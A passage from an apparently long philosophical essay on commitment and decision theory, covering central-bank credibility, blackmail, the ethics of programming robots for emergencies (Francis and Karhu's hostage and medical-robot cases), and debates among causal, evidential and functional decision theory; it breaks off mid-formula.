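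People have reason to consider that possibility. Jung and colleagues describe a "seesaw effect", in which a government grants independence by law and then regains control through its choice of governor. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, link rising populism within a country to weaker legal independence. President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay in her post while the case continues, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook*. The court said the Federal Reserve, unlike other agencies, has some independence, but according to Rugaber (2026), in *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*, it did not say how much.

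Reputation needs no law and no third party, but it does need a future. In Barro and Gordon's version, the bank announces a rate of inflation, and people expect that rate as long as the bank kept its word in the previous period. If it broke its word, they expect 4 for one period and then trust it again. Let $q$ be the weight that the bank puts on the next period relative to this one. With an announced rate of $\pi$, breaking the promise gains $\tfrac12(4-\pi)^2$ now and costs $\tfrac12q(16-\pi^2)$ later. At zero inflation the gain is 8 and the cost is $8q$, so the bank cheats whenever it gives the future any less weight than the present. The lowest rate it will stick to is

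$$\pi=\frac{4(1-q)}{1+q},$$

which is about 0.2 if $q$ is 0.9 and about 1.3 if $q$ is 0.5. Distrust that lasted for two periods instead of one would make zero inflation sustainable for any $q$ above about 0.62.

Longer punishments look even better in this model because they never happen. But if the bank controls inflation imperfectly and the public cannot tell an accident from a broken promise, people will sometimes stop trusting a bank that has done nothing wrong. The longer they stay distrustful, the more harm each mistake does. Barro and Gordon therefore expect the best length of punishment to be limited. They also note that the arrangement fails if everyone knows which period will be the last.

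Someone who expects many blackmailers can build a reputation in the same way. Refusing today loses 90 more than paying, so it is worthwhile if it prevents more than nine later demands for 10, ignoring any discount for delay. A causal decision theorist could then refuse without any commitment, because refusing has better effects than paying. Reputation can't help in Schwarz's $1 case, where the threat is the last of its kind, or in the toxin puzzle, where the billionaire makes only one offer.

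Schwarz's own proposal is to keep the decision theory and change what the agent cares about. A victim with enough pride would rather see himself and the blackmailer both ruined than submit. If the humiliation of paying feels like a further loss of more than 90, refusing is his better option when the threat arrives, and CDT recommends it. A blackmailer who can recognise such people leaves them alone. Schwarz says that if he had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, it would follow CDT and care what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. A similar change works even in the toxin puzzle, where Kavka concedes that a person who took pride in never breaking promises to herself could win the million.

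A change of goals needs no contract or enforcer and works even in a one-off encounter. Like the other methods, it fails when the forecast is wrong, so the proud victim loses the 100 whenever a blackmailer doesn't notice his pride. It can also do harm where nobody is making a forecast. Someone too proud to give in to a blackmailer may also be too proud to settle a lawsuit he is bound to lose, and Rogoff's banker resists inflation even in emergencies when society wants it. The programmer and the program now agree about what to do when the threat comes, but only because the programmer has given the program goals she does not share.

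## Robots programmed for emergencies: when programming is judged differently from acting

Someone who programs a self-driving car or an armed robot has to ask which rules are morally permissible as well as which work best. A natural approach is to ask what a person in the machine's place would be allowed to do. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, call this the Reduction to Acts Thesis: it is permissible to program an autonomous system to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. "Impartial" excludes any special permission that drivers may have to protect themselves or their own passengers.

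Francis and Karhu argue that the thesis is false. If it were true, a programmer could choose each rule by imagining what she should do at the controls. They also argue that a programmer may sometimes install behaviour that would be wrong for a person. Eggert (2023) raises the same possibility in *Autonomised harming* and calls it "peculiar".

Today's machines have no moral duties, so Francis and Karhu deny that there is anything a machine morally ought to do. They therefore reject the idea from which the thesis seems to follow, that a machine ought to do whatever a person ought to do because the effects are the same. The programmer gives the machine a disposition, which may produce the action once, a thousand times or never, so her decision is more like acquiring a disposition than performing an act.

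### A program that kidnappers can read

Suppose a police force replaces its hostage negotiators with robots that respond to every hostage-taking with immediate lethal force, killing the hostages as well as the kidnappers. The police publish the program, so anyone considering taking hostages knows they would almost certainly die, and probably nobody does it. Francis and Karhu think it may well be permissible to program the robots this way. Yet it seems wrong for a human operator to order such an attack when there are hostages in the building.

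Suppose, for illustration, that kidnappers take 100 hostages a year when people negotiate, and that five of the hostages die. Programming robots to kill every hostage would then save innocent lives only if it cut the number of hostages taken to fewer than five a year. A few kidnappers who panic, or who haven't heard about the robots, could make the program worse than negotiating. As with blackmail, the case for the harsh rule depends on how reliably other people foresee it. The operator at the scene only has to compare near-certain death for these hostages if the robots attack with a 5 per cent risk if people negotiate.

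Francis and Karhu make the same argument about a machine publicly programmed to destroy the world if nuclear weapons are launched, provided that rival states are certain to behave rationally and nothing can go wrong.

Francis and Karhu draw on Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that when other people can see our dispositions, we may be better off if we are disposed to do what is worse for us. It can then be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally, though Parfit holds that the act itself is still irrational. Proponents of FDT would say that the act is rational too. Francis and Karhu apply Parfit's distinction to morality, so they can defend the police who install the program without defending an operator who orders the same attack.

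They also think the thesis fails in the other direction. For instance, a negotiator might permissibly pay one ransom, but a robot publicly programmed to pay every ransom would attract kidnappers.

Perhaps the programmer should ask instead whether a person who faced the same pattern of situations would be permitted to acquire the disposition. Francis and Karhu call this idea the Reduction to Dispositions Thesis and leave open whether it is true. One reason to doubt it is that becoming willing to kill hostages might make a person's life worse even if no kidnapper ever appeared, but wouldn't harm a robot in this way.

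### A rare emergency in 100,000 cars

A program that nobody else knows about has no such effect on other people's behaviour. Talbot and colleagues argued in 2017 that the thesis can still fail in that case, because the programmer doesn't know whether the emergency will ever arise. They suggested that the benefit of an act counts in proportion to its probability, but that the moral objection to imposing a harm may not. It might be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, yet permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent risk of death for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing a billion headaches. A programmer could then permissibly program a machine to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, if the machine had only a 0.01 per cent chance of facing that choice.

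Francis and Karhu, who report the argument, would find it surprising if reasons against harming and reasons to benefit responded so differently to probability. Someone can think that no number of headaches outweighs a life without accepting this difference. Francis and Karhu cite a decision theory by Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach that gives killing this kind of priority while treating probabilities in the standard way.

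The argument also weakens at scale. If a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars and each has an independent 0.01 per cent chance of meeting the emergency, it should expect ten emergencies. The chance that none occurs is $0.9999^{100{,}000}$, or about 0.0045 per cent. The manufacturer is therefore almost certain to cause the harm and can't excuse the rule by calling the emergency unlikely. Oddly, if 100,000 owners each programmed one car, each could appeal to the low probability, although together they would cause as many deaths as the manufacturer. Stanford HAI's summary of a talk by Karhu lists the difference between one instance of an act and many as a separate way the reduction might fail.

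### Three patients and one drug

A programmer may know that an emergency will arise without knowing whom it will harm. In Francis and Karhu's main example, three unconscious patients have the same rare disease and are connected to a medical robot. Ali has blood type A, Bianca has type B and Annabelle has type AB. All three will soon enter the same stage of the disease, which is equally likely to be A, B or AB. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two unless they are treated. The only drug must go to all three patients or to none. It kills the patient who would have survived and cures the other two.

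| Stage | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

In Case One, a human operator knows that the disease has reached, say, stage A. Giving the drug would save the other two but kill Ali, who is in no danger. Most people think giving it is wrong, including many who would divert a runaway train from five people towards one.

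In Case Two, the disease has progressed, but the operator doesn't know which stage it has reached and must decide immediately. Each patient dies in two rows of the table without the drug and in one row with it, so the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Giving it now seems permissible.

In Case Three, the disease hasn't progressed yet, and a programmer must decide irrevocably whether the robot will give the drug when it does. The stage will be known by then, but she doesn't know it yet. Programming the robot to give the drug also cuts each patient's risk from 2/3 to 1/3, so it seems permissible too. If it is, and giving the drug in Case One is wrong, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false. Nobody predicts the program or changes their behaviour because of it. The only difference is that the programmer acts in everyone's prior interest, while the operator in Case One has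 to kill an identified person.

In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving used similar reasoning about cars. It held that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. Before anyone could identify the people the program would sacrifice, it would then have been in their interests too. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can name in advance. Yet it did not conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed killing by autonomous vehicles as wrong without exception. It compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags to decide whether manufacturers are liable for such deaths. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything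 that could reasonably be expected to minimise such risks. Manufacturers may install automated driving systems on the same terms. The commission did not reach a consensus on cases in which several lives are already in danger. German law has since barred vehicles from weighing personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, but *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that developers still need a clear statement about dilemmas of this kind.

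### Deciding as if one knew

The operator in Case Two doesn't know the stage, but she knows what she would think if she learned it. At stage A she would think it wrong to kill Ali, at stage B wrong to kill Bianca, and at stage AB wrong to kill Annabelle. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) propose the Principle of Full Information. Under this principle, if you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way now. It follows that the operator shouldn't give the drug in Case Two, and presumably that the programmer shouldn't install it in Case Three.

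Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve support the principle with a case that involves no killing. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second gives one child full sight and leaves the other with severely impaired sight, worth 0.65, and each child has an equal chance of either result. Its expected value for each child is 0.825, so a guardian who knew only the odds would choose it for either of them. But Teresa cares about equality, and if she knew which child would end up worse off, she would rightly choose the first medicine.

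Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should therefore choose it now. Guardians matter because they represent what is really good for the children, and a better-informed guardian does this better. Teresa already knows that if both guardians were fully informed, one would object to the risky medicine and she would side with that guardian. The guardians agree on the risky medicine now only because they lack this information.

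Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that some people think an unequal result is less unfair if the loser had an equal chance of winning. If Teresa agrees, she can count that chance as part of the outcome and may prefer the risky medicine in every state, which satisfies the principle. A defender of the medical robot could similarly argue that Ali's death after a fair risk is different from his death at the hands of an operator who knew it would be him. This argument might also distinguish the programmer from the ignorant operator. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that objective chances may contribute more to fairness than ignorance does, and in Case Two the stage is already fixed.

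Francis and Karhu instead argue that anyone with common-sense moral views should reject the principle. Many people think we should prevent one death rather than millions of headaches. But delivering aspirin adds traffic to the roads, and over millions of deliveries somebody will almost certainly die. If we must decide as we would with full information, we should stop delivering aspirin for headaches, which few people believe.

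The example suggests that deaths of identified people count for more than deaths that are only statistical. In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson defends such a preference by arguing that an increase in someone's chance of survival matters more when the chance is low. Suppose, for example, that the value of a survival chance is its square root. Saving one person from certain death is then worth 1. Removing a 15 per cent risk from each of ten people saves 1.5 lives on average but is worth only 10 × (1 − √0.85), or about 0.78. This reasoning can't explain the objection to giving the drug in Case One. The drug there takes two patients from no chance to certain survival and one patient the other way, so giving it still has the higher value under this formula. The objection has to come from the wrongness of killing.

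### One drug at a time

Francis and Karhu also argue directly for giving the drug, adapting an argument from Hare's *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016). Hare argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interest, and that many such acts can add up to an act towards a group.

In Case Four, the operator again doesn't know the stage but has three separate drugs, one for each patient. Ali's drug cuts his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else. If it kills him, the operator will have killed him rather than let him die, but that hardly justifies withholding the drug and doubling his risk. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient whose cancer is twice as likely to kill him as the operation is. The same reasoning holds for Bianca and Annabelle, whether or not the others have had their drugs. So the operator may give all three drugs, which has the same effect as giving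 the single drug in Case Two.

The Principle of Full Information doesn't forbid any one of these steps. Giving Ali his drug is better than withholding it if he needs it and worse if he doesn't, so no ranking of the two holds in every state. The principle applies only when the operator compares giving all three drugs with giving none.

A defender of the principle could reply that three permissible acts may together be impermissible, since the operator who gives all three drugs knows one of them will kill. But the defender would then have to tell the operator to withhold at least one drug. Withholding Ali's drug doubles his risk and helps neither of the others. That seems harder to justify to Ali than the risk of killing him, so the drug-by-drug argument is the strongest part of Francis and Karhu's case.

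It also commits them to a strange conclusion if the operator in Case Two could learn the stage by glancing at a screen. If she looks, common-sense morality forbids her to give the drug and two patients die, but if she doesn't look, she may give it and one dies. Before she looks, it is therefore in all three patients' interest that she not look, just as an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think a decision maker who can easily get the relevant information obviously should.

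### Why a utilitarian sees no gap

A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, gives the drug in every case. If the three lives are equally valuable, one death is better than two at every stage, so learning the stage doesn't change the choice. The clinic's algebra still applies, and the programmer and the operator agree. A utilitarian could still judge programming and acting differently in the hostage case, because publishing the program itself has effects.

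In common-sense morality, by contrast, giving the drug ranks above withholding it until the operator learns the stage, and below it afterwards, whichever stage it is. No standard that averages over the stages can produce this reversal, because an average can't favour giving the drug when every value in it favours withholding. In the clinic, planning and acting led to the same choice partly because both parties maximised expected utility. Here both parties share the same moral views, but those views don't take the form of maximising expected utility.

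John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that any standard for evaluating social options must be a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities if it meets two requirements. As Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) state them in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, the requirements are that society evaluates risky options by expected utility, and that it prefers an option if it gives everybody higher expected utility (ex ante Pareto). Such a standard can't give extra weight to people because they are badly off. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey calls this indifference to distribution the most disturbing feature of utilitarianism.

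Teresa's choice is a small example of the conflict. The equal medicine gives the children a total of 1.6 and the unequal one 1.65, so a utilitarian picks the unequal one whether or not she knows who will lose. Teresa would prefer the equal one if she knew. Before she knows, she must either choose against both children's expected interests or choose a medicine she knows she would reject with full information. Giving up expected utility doesn't remove the conflict, because Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that a version of the theorem needs only the weaker requirement of choosing an option if one would choose it in every state. They keep this requirement and give up the requirement to follow everyone's expected interests, whereas Francis and Karhu let expected interests count and give up the requirement to choose as one would with full information.

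### How much can prior interest justify?

Some policies in everyone's prior interest seem plainly wrong. Francis and Karhu mention Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill's example of a town that fits its ambulances with brakes that won't stop for a pedestrian if more than one patient on board would die as a result. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White discuss a machine that picks healthy people and kills them for their organs whenever this saves more lives. Under certain conditions, either policy could improve everyone's chances of survival. Francis and Karhu claim only that being in everyone's prior interest gives an act some justification. That is enough for their argument if one accepts their verdict on the medical robot, but a programmer would still not know when the justification is sufficient.

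It can also be unclear what is in everyone's prior interest. In Case Two, the drug improves the prospects of Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, but it is certain to kill "the patient whose blood type matches the stage", one of those three. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incompletely defined. One way of completing it makes it equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. The paper prefers another way, which avoids this.

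A different objection, from *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that if each person's prior prospects justify a risky practice, it is hard to explain why the eventual victims should receive compensation for the harm they suffer, rather than only for the risk. If the robot kills Ali, the reduction in his risk was no use to him, and it seems callous to treat it as settling what anyone owes his family.

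Johann Frick rejects the programmer's justification more directly. His 2015 Decomposition Test divides a procedure into stages, each involving a voluntary act by a person or by a machine that stands in for one. The procedure is permissible only if what it requires at every stage can be justified to each person at that time. The medical robot's procedure fails the test because nobody can justify the drug to Ali at stage A.

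Francis and Karhu answer that when the robot gives the drug, nobody is acting. People must justify how they programmed and deployed it, but there is no further act to justify. *'That's just weird'* (2025) reports that 16 of 46 experts on autonomous vehicles said fatal decisions are made outside the vehicle, with several of them naming its designers as the ones who decide. This suggests that the view isn't confined to philosophers, though people who agree about who decides can still disagree about what the designers may decide.

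Frick's main support for his test is a case in which a doctor can start a machine that picks ten of a hundred paraplegic children by lottery, performs lethal experiments on them and uses the results to cure the rest. He thinks this is wrong, but that the doctor may give all hundred a pill that cures 90 per cent of them and kills the others. Francis and Karhu change the case so that a button immediately kills ten random children. Doctors then learn the cure from the bodies, and none of the children object to this. No stage harms an identified child, so the procedure passes Frick's test, yet it seems just as wrong as the original case. Francis and Karhu conclude that the wrong lies in killing children in order to use their bodies. This removes Frick's evidence for the test but does not refute the test, since an act can be wrong for two reasons.

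### When somebody can override the robot

Suppose the programmer has installed the drug rule, the disease reaches stage A, and she can still stop the robot. By Francis and Karhu's reasoning, it was right to program the robot to give the drug, and now it seems right to stop it from killing Ali. But it is irrational to install a program one expects to override.

They suggest limiting their claim to programs that nobody can override later, as in Case Three. A programmer who foresees that she will stop the robot gains nothing by programming it to give the drug, so she doesn't. She is like the "sophisticated" agent who never plans to pay after a lost coin toss. The limit matters for the hostage robots too. If the police can call the robots off, kidnappers may expect the police to do so, and then the program no longer deters them.

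Alternatively, if it was permissible for the programmer to install the program, that might make it permissible to let it run. Francis and Karhu compare this to dividing resources among ten people who can't be asked for their consent. An equal division gives each person 10 units of well-being. An unequal one gives eight people 12 units and two people 5, an average of 10.6, so someone might hold a fair lottery to decide who gets which share. An equal division is still possible after the draw, and it might have been the best choice if there had been no lottery. But once the lottery has been held, one should plausibly honour the result, perhaps even if somebody else held it.

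In the same way, a programmer who gave each patient a better chance might be allowed to leave the robot alone at stage A. The comparison is weakest in what people stand to lose. The two losers of the lottery get a smaller share of something they didn't yet have, while Ali is healthy at stage A and will live if the programmer stops the robot.

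## Does the best policy settle what the program should do?

A programmer can usually show that a program does worse, on average, if it departs from the best policy. Philosophers disagree about whether a program that does so has decided badly. Most causal decision theorists think it hasn't, because they judge an act by what it can still affect. They take a conflict between the best policy and the best act to show only that committing to the policy in advance would have helped. Others think that the programmer and the program are answering different questions and can both be right. A third group holds that something is wrong with an agent whose choices go against its own best plan.

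### Riches for the irrational

The best-known argument against CDT is that people who follow it in Newcomb's problem end up with less money. Both sides agree that people who take both boxes, as CDT recommends, tend to leave with a thousand dollars, while people who take one tend to leave with a million. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) reports Allan Gibbard and William Harper's reply that if a good predictor rewards people in advance for being irrational, irrational people will get rich, and their money is no evidence that they chose well.

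In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis considers whether anyone could do the same to followers of EDT. He imagines a predictor who leaves a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that EDT condemns, whichever that is, and who convinces people that he has predicted them correctly. Lewis points out that this story contradicts itself, because EDT recommends any choice that is a near-certain sign that the million is there. The choice that earns the reward therefore can't be the one that EDT condemns.

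A defender of EDT can count this in its favour. A causal theorist can reply that EDT escapes only by making what is rational depend on the reward. Meacham thinks the causal theorist's answer shows little more than that her position is consistent. *Richness and rationality* argues that the argument from higher winnings doesn't resolve the dispute.

EDT also costs its followers money in some cases. In one that Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether she will win it. A CDT gambler ignores the announcement, since it gives her no information about what her bet can affect. She bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 ahead. An EDT gambler bets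 on the Red Sox every time, because if she hears that she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She can expect to finish $7 behind. A programmer would write "bet on the Yankees", because the rule affects which announcement the gambler hears, whereas the EDT gambler takes the announcement as given.

In 2004, Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered a defence of standard decision theory that also covers losses of this kind. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece leaves her better off by the size of that piece.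 She therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9, even though nobody predicts her choices and she forgets nothing.

If Eve could bind herself to stop after the hundredth piece, standard decision theory would permit it, and she would stay in Eden with nearly all of the apple. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that the theory is sound and that people do badly in this situation because they cannot bind themselves.

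In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz is sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent would have this power. But he thinks that binding turns the agent's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. It is rational for someone to bind herself before the prediction, and she will then take one box. In Schwarz's view, though, she still can't rationally decide to take one box once the boxes are in front of her.

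This view explains most of the earlier cases in the same way. The victim who pays the blackmailer, the bank that inflates and the program that keeps its $100 after tails all take the best action still open to them. Beforehand, each would have preferred a contract or law that ruled this action out.

The view has more trouble with a case raised in the discussion of *On Functional Decision Theory*. Three pilots fly a plane by majority vote. They have the same data and know that they reason alike. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have damaged one of them, in which case it would be better to divert to the nearest airport. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, but then something is probably wrong and diverting is better. Under CDT, it therefore seems that each pilot should vote to divert, so the plane never reaches its destination. Schwarz agrees that, intuitively, they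 should vote to continue, and he calls the result perplexing. He had said that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours, but he concedes that a problem of this type looks fairly easy to set up.

### Winning by which measure?

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case for FDT on the utility it earns. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the result depends on how one counts utility and which situations the agent is likely to face. He prefers to put different agents in the same situation, however it arose, and see which does better from there, rather than count utility over a lifetime. Selfish CDT agents generally win that comparison. With two open boxes, for instance, they leave with $1,000 more, whatever the boxes contain. He admits that he can't prove his test is better.

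Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run rather than having it. A causal theorist can then say that a one-boxer is rich because of what the predictor gave her, and that her own choice cost her $1,000.

Counting winnings over a lifetime doesn't guarantee that one-boxers get more either. In a scenario that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon predicts what people would do in Newcomb's problem and puts a million in the opaque box only for those who would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. If the predictors never err, the winnings are as follows.

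| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent that faces each problem once earns $1,000 more as a two-boxer. One-boxing is the better disposition only if Newcomb's problem makes up slightly more than half of these encounters.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. This excludes problems in which someone punishes people merely for following FDT. It arguably also excludes the Revenge, because its demon responds to how the agent behaves in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see why a demon who favours two-boxers should be less fair than a predictor who favours one-boxers. Causal theorists can also say that Newcomb's problem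 is not fair in this sense, since the winnings depend on what is in the closed box, which the agent doesn't control.

One of Schwarz's readers gives a more practical reason for ignoring the Revenge. People often decide whom to trust by judging character, and they rarely reward someone for being untrustworthy elsewhere. If so, one-boxers can expect to do better in a world like ours, though they would lose that advantage if demons like the one in the Revenge became common. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so many everyday cases that look like Newcomb's problem may not be examples of it.

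FDT agents can also do badly when nobody is trying to punish them. In Procreation, Schwarz's case of the man whose father may have followed FDT, an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and lives well. Readers of *On Functional Decision Theory* object that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence also depended on his father's reasoning, and so on back through the generations. The first man in the line would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replies that the man only needs some reason to believe his father's choice was the same, and that he could be mistaken.

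Another reader objects that the two agents face different problems, because staying childless gives the CDT agent a good life and the FDT agent no life at all. But this assumes what a defender of FDT has to prove. The man already exists, so a causal theorist will deny that "no life at all" is one of his possible outcomes.

### Building a program and judging its acts

Perhaps the winner depends on the measure because there are two things to measure. William MacAskill makes this case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but players do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. MacAskill thinks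 that defenders of FDT are mostly asking which procedure would earn an agent the most over its lifetime, so he finds it odd that they present the three theories as rivals.

His alternative is to apply one standard to everything, including acts, characters and rules. By CDT's standard, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, provided that other people can tell what sort of person one is. Parfit took a similar view of dispositions. Applied to monetary policy, this approach implies that a government is right to appoint a banker who dislikes inflation, and that a bank free to choose each year is right to inflate.

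Cole Wyeth divides the subject further in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Action theory treats the decision maker as separate from the rest of the world and studies which action is best. Policy theory is about which rule is best when others may be able to read the rule, as in Newcomb's problem. Agent theory is about what it would be best to build, given that the agent is a physical object with limited computing power. The best thing to build need not be an intelligent agent; Wyeth suggests that it might be a boat if a flood is coming.

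Wyeth would personally take one box in Newcomb's problem, because there seems to be a 50 per cent chance of being in the predictor's simulation, but would take both boxes if certain of not being simulated. Someone designing an agent for a world full of such predictors should make it take one box. Wyeth adds that, without experience of these predictors, it is unclear which patterns of neurons they would reward. Newcomb's Revenge exploits this uncertainty.

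MacAskill agrees that the best procedure depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow anything else. He also doubts that the best procedure would be any of the theories under discussion, because no brain could carry out their calculations at every moment. A good procedure would consist mostly of rough rules. Barnett concludes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that someone deciding what to put into a machine can ignore a problem the machine will never encounter, but someone looking for the ideal theory of rational choice cannot.

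MacAskill's main example is meant to show that a good procedure can be a very bad criterion. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right box. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying she expected the agent to take the right box. Nobody else is left in the universe, and no one will ever predict the agent's choices again.

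FDT recommends the left box, because an agent that gives that answer will almost certainly find no bomb there and save $100. This policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks taking the left box is absurd. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows the exact outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. The principle also requires taking the visible $1,000 and refusing to pay after tails.

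One of MacAskill's readers asks whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in the left box. If it does, the calculation above holds. If it sees an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb, so the programmer and the program agree. The example therefore supports MacAskill only if the predictor bases her forecast on what the agent would do when it sees a bomb. Even then, an agent that takes the left box dies to save $100 in cases that it knows are not its own.

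MacAskill also doubts that FDT is definite enough to serve as a criterion. A predictor who goes only by whether someone is Scottish or English isn't running anything like that person's decision procedure, so FDT presumably recommends taking both boxes. Whether two machines run the same procedure can also depend on how we interpret their output. Suppose a foreign calculator displays the same digits as an ordinary one but shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute the same thing if the foreign calculator's minus sign marks a positive number, but not if it has its usual meaning. A programmer can compare policies without settling which procedures count as the same, as long as she knows how the predictor will respond to each policy.

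Supporters of FDT could accept this division of labour. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests that they have been working out which commitments are worth making. It describes a "generalized precommitment", in which people commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. But Newcomb's Revenge shows that people can't say what would have been good to commit to without knowing which predictors they will meet.

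Separating the two questions has a drawback. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, warns that it can be problematic to tell people to decide by rules and then give the rules no part in what makes an act right. The problem is more serious for a program. A programmer may install "refuse" and then judge that the program acts wrongly when it refuses a threat that has arrived. But the program can't act on that judgement. If it did, it would be a program that pays, and blackmailers would treat it as one.

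Some philosophers doubt that the questions can be separated. According to a review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that decision theory cannot play one of its roles, such as guiding action, without playing the others, though the reviewer is less convinced. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* also keeps to a single question: it still judges acts, but changes the decision theory used to select them so that "What if everybody did that?" becomes relevant to a single act.

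### Agents that keep to their own plans

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that rational agents can carry out plans that they should abandon according to standard theory. Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people it expects to cooperate too, even though it could gain by cheating them, while a "straightforward maximiser" cheats whenever it would gain by doing so.

Suppose that both kinds of people play the twin programs' game, in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Half of the population is constrained, and the rest are straightforward maximisers. Two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate with probability $p$, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained person into cooperating with probability $q$, and otherwise both defect. The constrained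 then average $1+\tfrac12p-\tfrac12q$ and the straightforward maximisers average $1+q$, so the constrained do better if $p$ is more than three times $q$. As with blackmail, the result depends on how well people can judge one another's dispositions.

A causal theorist can accept this argument for acquiring the disposition. Gauthier also says that the acts the disposition leads to are rational. He later proposed a test for continuing with a plan: the agent must expect to do better by continuing than if it had never adopted the plan. The woman who has won a million by intending to drink the toxin passes this test, because drinking leaves her $990,000 better off than if she had never planned to drink. An agent asked for $100 after tails fails it, because paying leaves it $100 worse off than if it had never planned to pay. A victim whose policy of refusing has failed to prevent a threat also fails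 the test. Gauthier's agent therefore honours a bargain it has already gained from but won't carry out a deterrent that has failed, which makes its deterrents less likely to deter a blackmailer who knows this.

McClennen's "resolute" agent treats having chosen the best plan as a reason to carry it out, while a sophisticated agent must give up any plan it expects to abandon, or spend resources on a device that holds it to the plan. McClennen argues that the resolute agent does better by its own standards, since it gets the plan's benefits without needing the device. This suits the absent-minded driver, who only has to remember his plan and trust it. It is less clear how this applies to an agent that never had the chance to plan, such as one that first hears of the coin after it has landed tails. McClennen allows that what the agent would have resolved to do, had it considered the matter, can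 also count.

Arntzenius and his co-authors excused Eve on the grounds that she could not bind herself. Meacham answers that if she could, she would face a different problem with more options, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original. People have made the same excuse about randomising. In Death in Damascus, a man who could toss a coin that Death can't foresee would survive half the time, but that doesn't help a man without such a coin. The excuse would work if people who cannot bind themselves met disaster under every decision rule, but Meacham shows that they avoid it under some rules.

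His own example tells an agent to act as it would have wished to bind itself to act. A comprehensive strategy, $CS$, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its "cohesive expected utility" is

$$CoEU(CS)=\sum_i ic(w_i:CS)\,iu(w_i),$$

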